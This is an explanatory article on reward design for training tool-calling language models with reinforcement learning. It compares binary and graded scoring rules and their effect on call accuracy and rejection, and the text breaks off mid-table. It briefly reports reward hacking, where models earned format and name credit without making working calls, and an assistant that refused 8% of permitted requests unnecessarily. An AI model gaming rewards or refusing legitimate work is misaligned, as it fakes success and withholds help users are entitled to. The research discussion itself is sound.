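# Binary and graded rewards in reinforcement learning for tool-calling language models, and the trade-off between rejection and call accuracy

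## What is a tool-calling model, and how is it trained by reward?

A tool-calling language model can hand part of a task to other software, such as a search engine, a database or a payment system. The model only writes text. When that text contains a request in an agreed format, the surrounding application runs the named program and adds the result to the conversation. Tools make up for what a model's weights lack. For example, a model trained on old text will struggle to say who the president is today, but it can find out with a single search (Lambert, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

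Since 2025, a growing number of studies have used reinforcement learning to train models to call tools. The model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. Whoever writes the scoring rule must decide whether a nearly correct call gets partial credit or none. That choice affects how accurately the model calls tools and how often it calls them at all.

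### One request that needs a tool, and one that no tool fits

The application tells the model which tools exist. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Nemotron-Research-Tool-N1*, describe each tool by its name, a description in ordinary language, and its parameters (the values it needs in order to run). Developers usually write these descriptions in JSON, a text format of labelled fields. Two simplified ones might look like this:

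```json
[
  {
    "name": "get_weather",
    "description": "Get the current weather for a city.",
    "parameters": {
      "city": {"type": "string"},
      "unit": {"type": "string", "enum": ["celsius", "fahrenheit"]}
    }
  },
  {
    "name": "get_student_record",
    "description": "Look up a student's name, address and year of enrolment.",
    "parameters": {
      "student_id": {"type": "string"}
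    }
  }
]
```

Suppose a user asks for the weather in Paris in Celsius. The first tool fits, and the model should produce this tool call:

```json
{"name": "get_weather", "arguments": {"city": "Paris", "unit": "celsius"}}
```

The application runs `get_weather`, sends the result back, and the model writes a sentence for the user. OpenAI's *Function calling*, the company's guide for developers, sets out the same loop and notes that by default the model may make no call, one call or several. ("Function calling" is another name for tool calling.)

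Now suppose the user asks what mark student 4417 got in chemistry. The model has a tool about students, but the tool does not return marks, so the model should make no call and explain that it cannot look them up. *When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025) uses nearly the same example, with a tool for student records and a question about grades, because the mismatch is easy to miss.

Ross and colleagues distinguish four things a model can do with a request: call a tool, ask the user for missing information, admit that it cannot help, or answer directly. The last three all count as rejection in the plain sense that the model calls no tool, but they are not equally good. A score based only on whether the model called a tool would be the same for a model that invents a chemistry mark and one that admits that it cannot help.

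The possible outcomes depend on what the request needed:

| Request | What the model does | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Needs a call (weather in Paris) | Right tool, right arguments | Right call |
| Needs a call | Wrong tool, or wrong arguments | Wrong call |
| Needs a call | Makes no call | Skipped call |
| Needs no call (chemistry mark) | Makes no call | Correct rejection |
| Needs no call | Calls a tool anyway | Over-calling |

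Wrong calls are often small mistakes. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* warns that if a user asks about the weather without naming a place, a model may fill in "New York, NY". The call is well formed and would run without an error.

Zhou, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning*, define a decision failure as either a tool call the situation does not support or a direct answer where the situation required a call. The evaluation rules in *ToolTurns* (2026) give a full score to a dialogue that needed no tools and used none, and zero to one that needed tools but contains no call.

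Over-calling can make an answer worse as well as waste a little money. In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) had models describe people and things mentioned in real chat logs, once without web search and once with a compulsory search. For the open model GPT-OSS-120B, searching improved 44% of the 350 answers that had been weak or middling without it, but worsened 32% of the 150 that had already been good.

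When models could choose whether to search on this task, they often chose poorly. Llama 3.2 3B searched every time and Mistral Small 3.1 24B never did, so neither was doing much deciding. The best policy in hindsight would have searched on 57% of the items for Llama and 51% for Mistral. No real model has that hindsight, so the gap overstates what better training could recover.

### Learning from examples

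Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the simplest way to teach a model to call tools. The trainer collects requests paired with correct responses, then adjusts the model's weights to make it more likely to produce each response token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one). The request serves only as context, so the model isn't trained to produce it.

SFT teaches the format well, but it rewards copying. Zhang and colleagues point out that a call means the same thing if its arguments are reordered, yet SFT trains the model towards the one order in the example. They also argue that SFT models tend to memorise their training examples and cope poorly with new situations. *ToolRL* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model that had learned from long written-out reasoning reproduced phrases like "but wait" and then failed to reject an unsuitable tool. This is only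 one example, from a paper proposing a rival method, so it is limited evidence.

Ross and colleagues suggest that models call tools too eagerly because of their training data. Public training sets contain many examples of calling a tool when tools are available, and far fewer of not calling one. If so, changing the training method alone will not fix the problem. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, built their reinforcement learning data from existing SFT datasets, so any shortage of no-call examples in those datasets could carry over.

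### Learning from scores

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts the task itself instead of copying examples. Each complete attempt is called a rollout, and a scoring function gives it a number called the reward.

In the older form of this training for chatbots, a second neural network, trained on human preferences, supplies the reward. For tool calls, a short program can do this more simply. It splits the call into a tool name and arguments and compares these with a reference answer, so the order of the arguments doesn't matter. The program checks only the call, so nobody has to write out the reasoning that should precede it. Lambert describes the general method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, as a cycle of sampling several answers to each question, moving the model towards the correct ones, and repeating over the same data.

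Most of the studies of tool-calling rewards do this with an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics problems. The difficulty it addresses is that a raw reward means little on its own. A score of 0.5 is a good result on a hard request and a poor one on an easy request. Earlier algorithms such as PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) train an extra network to predict how well the model ought to do. GRPO compares the model with itself:

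1. Take one request and sample a group of rollouts from the current model. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 per question.
2. Score every rollout with the reward function.
3. Compute each rollout's advantage, meaning how far its reward lies above or below the group's average, in units of the group's standard deviation.
4. Update the weights so that rollouts with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

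For a group of $G$ rollouts with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of rollout $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Two mechanisms help limit how much the update in step 4 changes the model. Clipping removes the incentive to change a rollout's probability by more than a set proportion in one round, and a penalty applies as the model moves away from a reference copy of itself.

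Take the weather request again, with a group of four and a reward of 1 for a fully correct call and 0 for anything else:

| Rollout | Outcome | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| `get_weather`, Paris, Celsius | Right call | 1 | +1.73 |
| `get_weather`, Paris, Fahrenheit | Wrong call (one argument) | 0 | −0.58 |
| `get_student_record`, "Paris" | Wrong call (wrong tool) | 0 | −0.58 |
| No call, invents a temperature | Skipped call | 0 | −0.58 |

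The mean reward is 1/4, or 0.25. The rewards differ from it by 0.75, −0.25, −0.25 and −0.25. The squares of these differences average 0.1875, and the square root of that, 0.433, is the standard deviation. So the right call has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73, and each of the others has an advantage of −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58.

In this calculation, every token in a rollout shares the rollout's advantage, so the update pushes down the second attempt's correct tool and city as hard as its mistaken "Fahrenheit". The calculation also treats choosing the wrong unit the same as making no call at all.

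Conventions for calculating the standard deviation differ, as *OR Else* (2026) notes. Qian and colleagues divide by the number of rollouts, as above. Dividing by one fewer, as statisticians often do, would give advantages of 1.5 and −0.5, which changes the size of the step but not its direction.

Dividing by the standard deviation gives rare successes large advantages. With 0-or-1 rewards, a single success in a group of $G$ rollouts has an advantage of $\sqrt{G-1}$, which is 1.73 in a group of four and nearly 8 in a group of 64. Lambert describes this as a bias towards requests on which almost all rollouts succeed or almost all fail. Some researchers remove the division for that reason, though Lambert adds that a rare success on a hard problem may be what the model should learn from. If all rollouts in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from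 that group.

### Binary, graded and shaped rewards

The reward in the example is binary, meaning the model gets full credit if everything required is right and the lowest score otherwise. Zhang and colleagues use a binary reward. A graded reward gives partial credit for a partly right output, such as the right tool with one wrong argument. Trainers face the same choice when they teach models to program. Some reward only code that passes every test, while others give credit in proportion to the tests passed. A shaped reward adds terms for behaviour that the trainer expects to help, such as correct formatting or fewer calls.

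A graded reward might give the Fahrenheit call a third of a point, roughly what one component of the reward in *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) gives for a correct tool name with wrong parameters. The group's mean reward then rises to 1/3, and the advantages become +1.63 for the right call, 0 for the Fahrenheit call, and −0.82 for each of the other two. Training now neither encourages nor discourages the Fahrenheit call, and it discourages the skipped call more strongly. If the credit were above a third, training on this group would reinforce a wrong call.

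The chemistry request needs its own rule because it has no correct call to compare with. *Synthesize and Reward* gives such examples a reward of 1 for making no call and 0 for making any. If one rollout in four declines, it receives the same +1.73 as the right call did above, and the model moves towards declining. Scoring only the final answer does not push the model this way because, as *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) observes, a needless call does not lower the reward if the answer is correct. That paper uses a shaped reward instead, in which a second language model judges whether each call was necessary and the trainer deducts a penalty for those that were not.

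Researchers disagree about whether partial credit teaches better calling. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a simple binary reward works best for tool calls, while Qian and colleagues conclude that breaking the reward into finer parts makes learning more stable and more effective. Both papers are from 2025 and use GRPO. Another open question is whether a reward can teach a model to avoid calling when no tool fits, without also teaching it to skip calls it should make. This is hard to tell from an average score over both kinds of request, because the score can rise through more accurate calls or through more rejections.

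## How is a tool call scored?

Most published rules for scoring a model's tool call compare it with a reference call on the tool's name, the parameter names, and the parameter values. They differ mainly in how much of the call must be correct before the model receives any reward.

One example will do for all of them. Suppose `get_weather` also takes a day, and a user asks for tomorrow's weather in Paris in Celsius. Here are the reference call and, below it, the model's call:

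```json
{"name": "get_weather", "arguments": {"city": "Paris", "day": "tomorrow", "unit": "celsius"}}
{"name": "get_weather", "arguments": {"city": "Paris", "day": "tomorrow", "unit": "fahrenheit"}}
```

The model picked the right tool and the right three parameter names, but only two of the three values are right.

### All or nothing

The strictest rule is the one that Zhang and colleagues used to train their Tool-N1 models:

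$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the format is correct and the call matches the reference} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The format is correct if the reply contains reasoning inside one pair of tags and a tool call inside another. The call matches the reference if it has the same tool name and arguments. The Fahrenheit call has one wrong value, so it scores 0.

Exact matching can mark a usable call as wrong. For example, "Paris, France" does not match "Paris", though many weather services would treat them alike. The paper is unclear about optional arguments. In its prose, only the required arguments have to be correct, but under its formal definition every argument has to match, so a call with one harmless extra argument earns 0.

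Zhang and colleagues also tested two softer versions. The first gives 0.2 for a correct reasoning format even if the call is wrong, and the second adds another 0.2 for the right function name. A fully correct reply still earns 1 under both. Under the second version, the Fahrenheit call earns 0.4, and its correct city and day add nothing. The team kept the binary rule and attributed the softer versions' weaker results to reward hacking, in which a model earns reward for the format and function name without making a call that works.

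### Adding up the parts

Qian and colleagues give credit for each part of the call separately. Write $G$ for the reference calls and $P$ for the model's calls, with $N_G$ and $N_P$ for the sets of tool names in each. The program pairs each reference call $G_j$ with one of the model's calls, $P_j$, and computes three scores:

$$r_{\text{name}} = \frac{|N_G \cap N_P|}{|N_G \cup N_P|}$$

$$r_{\text{param}} = \sum_{j} \frac{|\text{keys}(G_j) \cap \text{keys}(P_j)|}{|\text{keys}(G_j) \cup \text{keys}(P_j)|}$$

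$$r_{\text{value}} = \sum_{j} \; \sum_{k \in \text{keys}(G_j)} \mathbb{1}\big[G_j[k] = P_j[k]\big]$$

The score has three parts. The first is the number of tool names that the two sets share, divided by the number that appear in either. The second is the same ratio for parameter names, added up over the calls. The third is the number of correct parameter values. If there are several calls, the program chooses the pairing that gives the highest total.

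It then divides the total by the maximum possible score, $S_{\text{max}}$, and rescales the result to lie between −3 and 3:

$$R_{\text{correct}} = 6 \cdot \frac{r_{\text{name}} + r_{\text{param}} + r_{\text{value}}}{S_{\text{max}}} - 3$$

$S_{\text{max}}$ is 1 for the tool names, plus 1 for each reference call and 1 for each parameter in those calls. A reply also gets one format point if it contains the required parts in the right order, so the full reward ranges from −3 to 4.

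The Fahrenheit call scores 1 for the tool name, 1 for the parameter names and 2 for the values. That is 4 out of 5, which rescales to 6 × 0.8 − 3 = 1.8, and the format point brings it to 2.8. This is 83% of the way from the lowest possible reward to the highest, whereas the same call got 0% under the binary rule.

The range of −3 to 3 sets how much correctness counts relative to format, since correctness can change the reward by up to 6 and format by only 1. The range is otherwise arbitrary. GRPO measures each reward against its own group, so shifting all the rewards equally or scaling them by the same factor changes nothing.

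Each parameter value counts as much as the tool name, so the name makes up a smaller share of the correctness score when a call has more parameters. The name is worth a fifth of the score with three parameters and a tenth with eight.

A reply that omits a call can also earn partial credit. Suppose the user also wanted train times, which require a second tool with two parameters, but the model made only the weather call and got it fully right. The name score is 1/2, the parameter-name score is 1 and the value score is 3, for a total of 4.5 out of 8, or 0.375 after rescaling. The binary rule gives this reply 0.

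Qian and colleagues compared their reward with three coarser versions. They call the first "finegrained", although the original is finer. The scores below assume that the program divides by each version's maximum.

| Version | What earns credit | Fahrenheit call | Reward with format point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Overlap of tool names, overlap of parameter names, each right value | 4 of 5 | 2.8 |
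| "Finegrained" | Exactly the right tool names, exactly the right parameter names, each right value | 4 of 5 | 2.8 |
| "Intermediate" | The right tool names, and each call's arguments as a complete set | 1 of 2 | 1 |
| "Coarse" | Everything right at once | 0 of 1 | −2 |

The first two versions agree here only because every parameter name is right. If the model had left out the unit, the original would give two thirds of a point for parameter names and the "finegrained" version would give none.

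The "coarse" version, the strictest reward in its paper's comparison, resembles Tool-N1's binary rule except that it still scores format separately. A perfect reply earns 4, a well-formatted wrong call earns −2 and a badly formatted one earns −3. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, those rewards become 1, 0.14 and 0. That is very close to the softer, partial-credit rule in which Zhang and colleagues gave 0.2 for format alone, and the two would act almost alike under GRPO.

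### Credit for the wrong tool

Because the formula from Qian and colleagues adds up the parts, calling the wrong tool can earn the same reward as getting one argument value wrong. Suppose the tool list also includes `get_water_temperature`, which takes the same three parameters, and the model calls it with Paris, tomorrow and Celsius. Every argument agrees with the reference, but the tool is wrong. The call scores 0 for the tool name, 1 for the parameter names and 3 for the values. The total is 4 out of 5, which gives a reward of 2.8, the same as for the Fahrenheit call.

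In *MATCH*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) call this credit leakage. They object that arguments mean nothing without their tool, so matching arguments should not count when the tool is wrong. The leakage also grows with the number of parameters. A call to the wrong tool with all $k$ arguments right earns $(k+1)/(k+2)$ of the correctness points, which is 80% for three parameters and 90% for eight.

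In training, this can reinforce the wrong tool. For example, a group might contain four rollouts: a perfect call, the Fahrenheit call, the water-temperature call and a reply with no call. Their rewards are 4, 2.8, 2.8 and −3, with an average of 1.65 and a standard deviation of 2.73. The water-temperature call has an advantage of +0.42, so the update makes it more likely.

All of this follows from the formula as printed. An implementation could avoid the problem by comparing arguments only between calls to the same tool.

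MATCH builds that condition into the reward. For a reference call and one of the model's calls, the score is:

$$s = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{wrong tool} \\ 0.4 & \text{right tool, wrong parameter names} \\ 0.7 & \text{right tool and parameter names, at least one wrong value} \\ 1 & \text{everything right} \end{cases}$$

The Fahrenheit call earns 0.7 and the water-temperature call earns 0. If a request needs several calls, the program averages the scores over the reference calls. A small extra term rewards correct formatting, and a reply that leaves out a required call gets a fixed penalty.

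This rule is stricter about arguments than the sum. One wrong value out of eight lowers the score by 0.3, the same as eight wrong values, and one missing parameter name lowers it by 0.6. The rule is looser about extra calls, which don't change the score. A reply with the correct weather call and an unnecessary water-temperature call gets the full tool score of 1. Under the sum, the same reply gets 3.4 instead of 4 because the extra name lowers the overlap, and under Tool-N1's rule it gets 0.

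Liu (2026), in *ToolRLA*, tackles the problem by multiplying the parts. This was a separate project, to train an assistant for financial advisers that looks up portfolios, funds and market data. Its correctness score is

$$R_{\text{cor}} = S_{\text{name}} \times S_{\text{comp}} \times S_{\text{acc}}$$

$S_{\text{name}}$ is 0 if the model calls a tool that does not exist, and 1 otherwise. $S_{\text{comp}}$ is the share of the required tools that the model called. $S_{\text{acc}}$ is the accuracy of the parameters, which the trainer measures by running the calls in a sandbox, a test copy of the real system. If any factor is zero, the score is zero.

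If the sandbox counts two of three parameters as right, the Fahrenheit call earns 1 × 1 × 2/3 = 0.67. The water-temperature call earns 0 because the model called none of the required tools, which makes $S_{\text{comp}}$ 0. $S_{\text{name}}$ is still 1 because the tool exists. On longer tasks, a wrong call may not reduce the score to 0. If a request needs two tools and the model calls one of them plus a wrong one, $S_{\text{comp}}$ is 1/2 and the reply can still earn half the credit.

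Running the calls may be fairer than comparing strings, since a sandbox could accept "Paris, France" where a string comparison could reject it. But it also adds a way for scoring to fail. Liu reports that a renamed field in the live system once caused accuracy scores of zero for two days.

Besides correctness, the ToolRLA reward gives up to 1 point for good formatting and up to 1 point for taking no more steps than necessary. It subtracts 10 points if the reply breaks a financial rule, for instance by promising a return. A reply with full marks for correctness, formatting and number of steps therefore earns 3 points, or −7 if it breaks a rule.

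Here are the scores for the two wrong calls and for making no call at all:

| Rule | Right tool, wrong unit | Wrong tool, right arguments | No call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-N1 (0 to 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tool-N1, partial credit for format and name (0 to 1) | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |
| ToolRL (−3 to 4) | 2.8 | 2.8 | −3 |
| MATCH, tool score only (at most 1) | 0.7 | 0 | Fixed penalty, below 0 |
| ToolRLA, correctness only (0 to 1) | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |

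Under ToolRL and MATCH, a model that is unsure which tool to use does better by guessing than by making no call.

### How much do the two remedies help?

Both papers report ablations, experiments that remove or replace one component of a method to measure its effect. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with three different rewards on the same 4,000 examples that Qian and colleagues used. They tested the trained models on API-Bank, a set of dialogues involving 73 tools, and on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), the benchmark that most of these studies use.

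Their method also includes a curriculum, which chooses the training requests for each round. It keeps requests of about average difficulty for the current model and adds some of the hardest ones. The team ran each reward with the curriculum and without it. These are the overall accuracies, in percent:

| Reward | API-Bank, all data | API-Bank, curriculum | BFCL, all data | BFCL, curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
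| Binary | 60.47 | 64.82 | 53.91 | 57.38 |
| ToolRL's sum | 64.32 | 65.33 | 57.73 | 60.05 |
| MATCH's gated score | 66.67 | 72.19 | 59.62 | 62.87 |

The gated score gave the best result in every column. The curriculum estimates difficulty from the rewards, so changing the reward also changes which requests the model trains on. Comparing the rewards without the curriculum is therefore fairer, and in that comparison the gated score beat the sum by 2.4 points on API-Bank and 1.9 on BFCL.

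Those margins are small. When Liu and colleagues kept the gate and the curriculum and changed only the weights on the tool name, parameter names and parameter values, API-Bank accuracy ranged from 69.3% to 72.5%. That spread is wider than the gain from replacing the sum, but every setting beat the combination of the sum and the curriculum, which reached 65.3%.

The ablation also changes several things at once. Unlike the sum, MATCH has a gate, requires a complete match of the parameter names, gives no credit for individual values and penalises missing calls. Running the paper's own reward without the gate would have isolated the gate's effect, but the paper reports no such run.

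A further test removed parts of the gated score. Rewarding the tool name alone gave 64.2% on API-Bank, adding the parameter names raised this to 69.5%, and the full score gave 72.2%. Surprisingly, rewarding only the tool name did almost as well as the binary reward, which requires everything to be right and reached 64.8% with the same curriculum.

Without the curriculum, the gains on BFCL did not come from declining more often. Irrelevance detection, the benchmark's score for declining when none of the offered tools fits, was between 76% and 78% under all three rewards. The gated score's lead over the sum was largest on multi-turn conversations, at 15.4% against 11.3%. With the curriculum, irrelevance detection fell to 62.9% under the binary reward but was about 80% under the other two.

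The ToolRLA ablation is cleaner, because Liu kept the same components and changed only whether the correctness score multiplied or added them. Liu used Qwen3-14B, already trained on example dialogues, and tested it on 500 real queries from the advisers' system. The model completed 88% of the tasks with a tool error rate of 15% when the components were multiplied, compared with 80% and 22% when they were added.

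Liu attributes this to the model making up for wrong tools with accurate parameters, which is another case of credit leakage. That is plausible, but the paper breaks down errors by type only for the finished system, so it doesn't show that wrong tools caused the difference. The queries are also private, so nobody else can repeat the test.

In the same study, a binary reward did slightly better than the additive one, completing 82% of tasks against 80%. That gap is ten queries out of 500, too few to rank the two. In the MATCH results, by contrast, the additive reward beat the binary one in all four columns. The only finding common to both papers is that partial credit works better when it depends on choosing the right tool.

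### When there is no reference call

Every rule so far needs some record of what the model should have done. A learned scorer, usually called a reward model, can work without one. It is a network trained on examples of good and bad calls, and it takes the request, the tools and the model's call and returns a score. It can score calls for requests that have no reference, accept two wordings of the same argument, or rate one call in the middle of a long task without waiting for the final answer. However, the scorer can be wrong, and its errors are harder to predict than those of a program that compares two dictionaries. A model trained with reinforcement learning tends to find and exploit these errors.

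Even when a record exists, none of the four rules handles it well if the recorded answer is to make no call, as with the earlier request for a chemistry mark.

Tool-N1's prompt does not allow the model to decline to make a call. Zhang and colleagues instruct the model to give its reasoning and a tool call in the same reply, and the format check requires the tags for each. A model that only explains that it cannot look up marks fails the check and earns 0. An empty list inside the tool-call tags might pass, but the team describes no such training examples. It split the longer conversations into steps that each had a call to predict, so training on those steps never rewards declining.

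Liu and colleagues exclude from the training updates any request that should be answered directly. Training on these requests would have added little under their formula. With no reference calls to match, the tool score is 0 whether or not the model calls a tool, so only the format term could make the rewards differ.

Even so, the model trained with MATCH reached 80.4% on irrelevance detection, compared with 62.7% for the original model in Qian and colleagues' evaluation. A model can evidently get better at declining without any direct reward for it. Perhaps training a model to choose between tools also improves its ability to detect when none fits, but the paper does not test this.

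In ToolRLA, the coverage factor divides by the number of required tools, so it is zero divided by zero when no tools are required. The efficiency term has the same problem if the shortest solution contains no calls. Liu handled one kind of refusal, over financial regulations, partly in a later training stage that used pairs of better and worse replies. At first, this made the model refuse unnecessarily in 8% of cases. Adding about 300 pairs that favoured helpful replies over overcautious ones and changing one training setting cut that to 1.5%.

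The gap matters most for ToolRL, because its training data includes requests that need no tool call. Qian and colleagues took half of their examples from a dataset they describe as teaching when to use tools and when to respond directly, and their prompt allows a written response in place of a call. If the model calls a tool when none is needed, the formula works, giving a name overlap of 0 out of 1 and a correctness score of −3. If the model correctly makes no call, both sets of names are empty and the overlap is 0/0. (The parameter-name score has the same flaw for any tool that takes no parameters.) The "finegrained" and "coarse" versions avoid this because they check whether the two sets are equal, and two empty sets are equal.

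The paper states no convention for 0/0. A correct rejection earns 4 (3 plus the format point) if the code counts 0/0 as a perfect match, but −2 (−3 plus the format point) if the code counts it as 0.

This difference may disappear under GRPO. Suppose one rollout in four declines to call a tool, while the other three call one, miss the format point and earn −3 each. The rejection has the highest reward whether it earns 4 or −2, and dividing by the standard deviation gives it an advantage of +1.73 in both cases.

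The convention does matter if the other three replies include a written response alongside the needless call. The format rule requires only that the required parts appear in the right order, so those replies could earn the format point too. With 0/0 counted as 0, all four replies would earn −2, and the model would learn nothing from the group about when to decline.

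## What does the model learn from each kind of score?

Under GRPO, a reward affects training only when it gives different scores to rollouts in the same group. A binary reward often gives the whole group the same score. Partial credit distinguishes between more of the rollouts, but it also reinforces some that are wrong.

### When every rollout gets the same score

Suppose a model gets a request right 5% of the time and the trainer samples four rollouts. The chance that all four fail is 0.95⁴, or about 81%, and under a binary reward the model learns nothing from such a group. Sampling eight rollouts instead of four raises the chance of at least one success from about 19% to about 34%.

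A group in which every rollout succeeds is equally uninformative. *VeriGate* (2026) gives the chance that a group carries no signal, for a success rate $p$ and a group of $G$ rollouts:

$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

The rest of the time, the group contains both a success and a failure:

| Success rate | Mixed groups, 4 rollouts | Mixed groups, 8 rollouts | Mixed groups, 64 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 8% | 47% |
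| 5% | 19% | 34% | 96% |
| 50% | 88% | 99% | Nearly 100% |
| 95% | 19% | 34% | 96% |

The problem is easy to miss because the usual loss and accuracy curves can look stable even when the updates have stopped doing anything useful (*Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, 2026).

Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*, measured the waste in tool-calling training. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on single requests and Qwen3-4B on multi-turn conversations, using an exact-match reward and eight rollouts per request. Only about 20% of requests produced rollouts with different rewards, even though they had already filtered the data, for instance by dropping single requests on which two trial rollouts were both right or both wrong. The waste was greater in larger models.

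Part of this waste comes from requests the model already gets right every time. Partial credit can't help with these, because every rollout already gets the full score. The team skipped such requests for an epoch or two (an epoch is one pass through the training data). For most of training, a request with eight correct rollouts in one epoch had a more than 80% chance of the same result in the next. By skipping these requests and updating only on the most contrasting rollouts, the team reached comparable accuracy 1.7 times faster on single requests and 2.6 times faster on conversations.

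The share of uninformative groups can also grow as a model improves. In *PAPO* (2026), it rose from about 40% to 69% while Qwen2.5-7B trained under a binary reward, and accuracy levelled off over the same period.

Partial credit might provide a training signal in all-failed groups. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) compared checkpoints from two versions of GRPO and found that models with more all-failed problems performed worse, with a correlation of −0.86. However, a weaker model will fail more problems outright whatever the reason for its weakness, so the correlation doesn't show that the missing signal caused the worse performance.

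Failures can also provide a training signal without partial credit. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) drops the comparison with the group and gives every success an advantage of +1 and every failure −1. When all the attempts in a group fail, training then makes each of them less likely. On average this raises the chance of a success next time, but it penalizes a wrong unit as much as a wrong tool.

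### Why a little partial credit can act like full credit

Under the softer rule that Zhang and colleagues tested, a Fahrenheit call earns 0.4 and a call to `get_water_temperature` earns 0.2. Compare a group of three Fahrenheit calls and one `get_water_temperature` call with a group of three right calls and one complete failure:

| Group | Rewards | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
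| Three Fahrenheit calls, one wrong tool | 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.087 | +0.58, +0.58, +0.58, −1.73 |
| Three right calls, one failure | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.75 | 0.433 | +0.58, +0.58, +0.58, −1.73 |

The advantages are identical. The gap between the rewards is five times smaller in the first group, but the standard deviation is too, so dividing by it cancels the difference. GRPO therefore reinforces the least bad failures as strongly as it would reinforce successes.

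Making the partial credit smaller does not help. Rewards of 0.21, 0.21, 0.21 and 0.2 would give practically the same advantages. (Trainers usually add a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, which changes the result only slightly.)

The amount does matter once some rollouts are fully right. Suppose a right call earns 1, a partly right call earns $c$, and anything else earns 0. If a share $p$ of the model's calls are right and a share $m$ are partly right, the average reward is $p + cm$. A partly right call beats that average when

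$$c > \frac{p}{1-m}$$

If 5% of calls are right and 50% have the wrong unit, the threshold is 0.05/0.5, or 0.1. All the graded rules described earlier give the Fahrenheit call more than that, so each reinforces it on average. If 40% of calls are right and 50% have the wrong unit, the threshold rises to 0.8. MATCH's reward of 0.7 would then discourage the Fahrenheit call, while ToolRL's reward, which is 0.83 on this scale, would still encourage it.

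Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CoRPO*, found the same effect in real training. They trained Qwen3-8B to judge which of two answers to a coding or maths problem was correct, with rewards of 1 or 0.5 for a right judgement and −1 or −2 for a wrong one. One wrong judgement earned −1 in a group that averaged −1.125, so its advantage was +0.125 before any division by the standard deviation. In an early training batch, 18% of all rollouts were failures with a positive advantage.

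The remedy stops the average from falling below a fixed threshold for correctness, here 0, so no failure can have a positive advantage. With this change, the model trained on coding problems fell from 67.1% to 65.5% in average accuracy on coding but rose from 60.2% to 61.7% on maths. Reinforcing some failures evidently did not hurt this model's coding.

*GDEPO* (2026) shows that a correct output can also have a negative advantage when the reward has several parts. Suppose that, in a group of four replies scored with ToolRL's reward, three are perfect and earn 4 each, while the last makes the right call but has a formatting error and earns 3. The last reply's advantage is −1.73, the same as if it had failed completely.

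### Can changing the division fix this?

The simplest change is to subtract the group's average and leave out the division. *SLAI T-Rex-V2* (2026) describes a system trained this way to write programs for planning and scheduling problems. A program that runs but gives the wrong answer earns 0, one with no feasible solution earns −0.1, and one with a basic syntax error earns −0.15. In a group of three wrong answers and one syntax error, each wrong answer would have an advantage of about +0.04 and the syntax error about −0.11. In a group with rewards of 1, 1, 1 and 0, each success would have an advantage of +0.25. The failures still provide a signal, but a much weaker one than successes do.

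Leaving out the division worked less well with ToolRL's reward. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct five times with each method, on the same data as Qian and colleagues. Without the division, the model made good gains in correctness but failed to learn the format reliably.

GDPO instead computes a separate advantage for each part of the reward and adds them together, so that differences in format don't hide differences in correctness, or vice versa. But ToolRL's correctness score is graded, so in a group of wrong calls, the least bad one would still get a large advantage from that score.

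*CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) changes the divisor so that it depends on how the parts of the reward vary together rather than on their size. In the group of three Fahrenheit calls above, only the credit for the tool name varies, so the divisor is 1 and the advantages are just +0.05 and −0.15. The method raised accuracy on API-Bank compared with ordinary GRPO, from 53.3% to 54.4% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 61.3% to 65.3% for Qwen3-4B-Thinking. It also changes the balance between requests in other ways, so weaker reinforcement of failures may not explain the gains.

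### Why a model can stall on partly right outputs

Reinforcing a partly right call is useful if it leads the model towards the right one, but the model may instead keep making partly right calls. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, recommends replacing pass/fail rewards with graded ones so that hard problems still provide a training signal. But it also reports that in one of its own runs, the reward held at 0.50 while accuracy fell.

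Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analysed when this happens. They start with a simplified model that has one request and a fixed list of possible outputs. Each output $y$ has a score, called a logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. If the outputs have nothing in common, training changes each logit at the rate

$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - V\big)$$

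where $\pi(y)$ is the output's current probability, $r(y)$ is its reward, and $V$ is the average reward. A common output with a fairly good reward can therefore grow faster than a rare output with the best reward.

One of the paper's simulations has five outputs: one fully right, one partly right and three bad. The fully right output earns 1 and the bad ones earn −1. The partly right output earns 0.8 in one version and −1 in the other. At the start, the logits change at these rates:

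| Output | Starting probability | Rate with partial credit (0.8) | Rate without it (−1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully right | 0.05 | +0.05 | +0.095 |
| Partly right | 0.50 | +0.40 | −0.05 |
| Each bad output | 0.15 | −0.15 | −0.015 |

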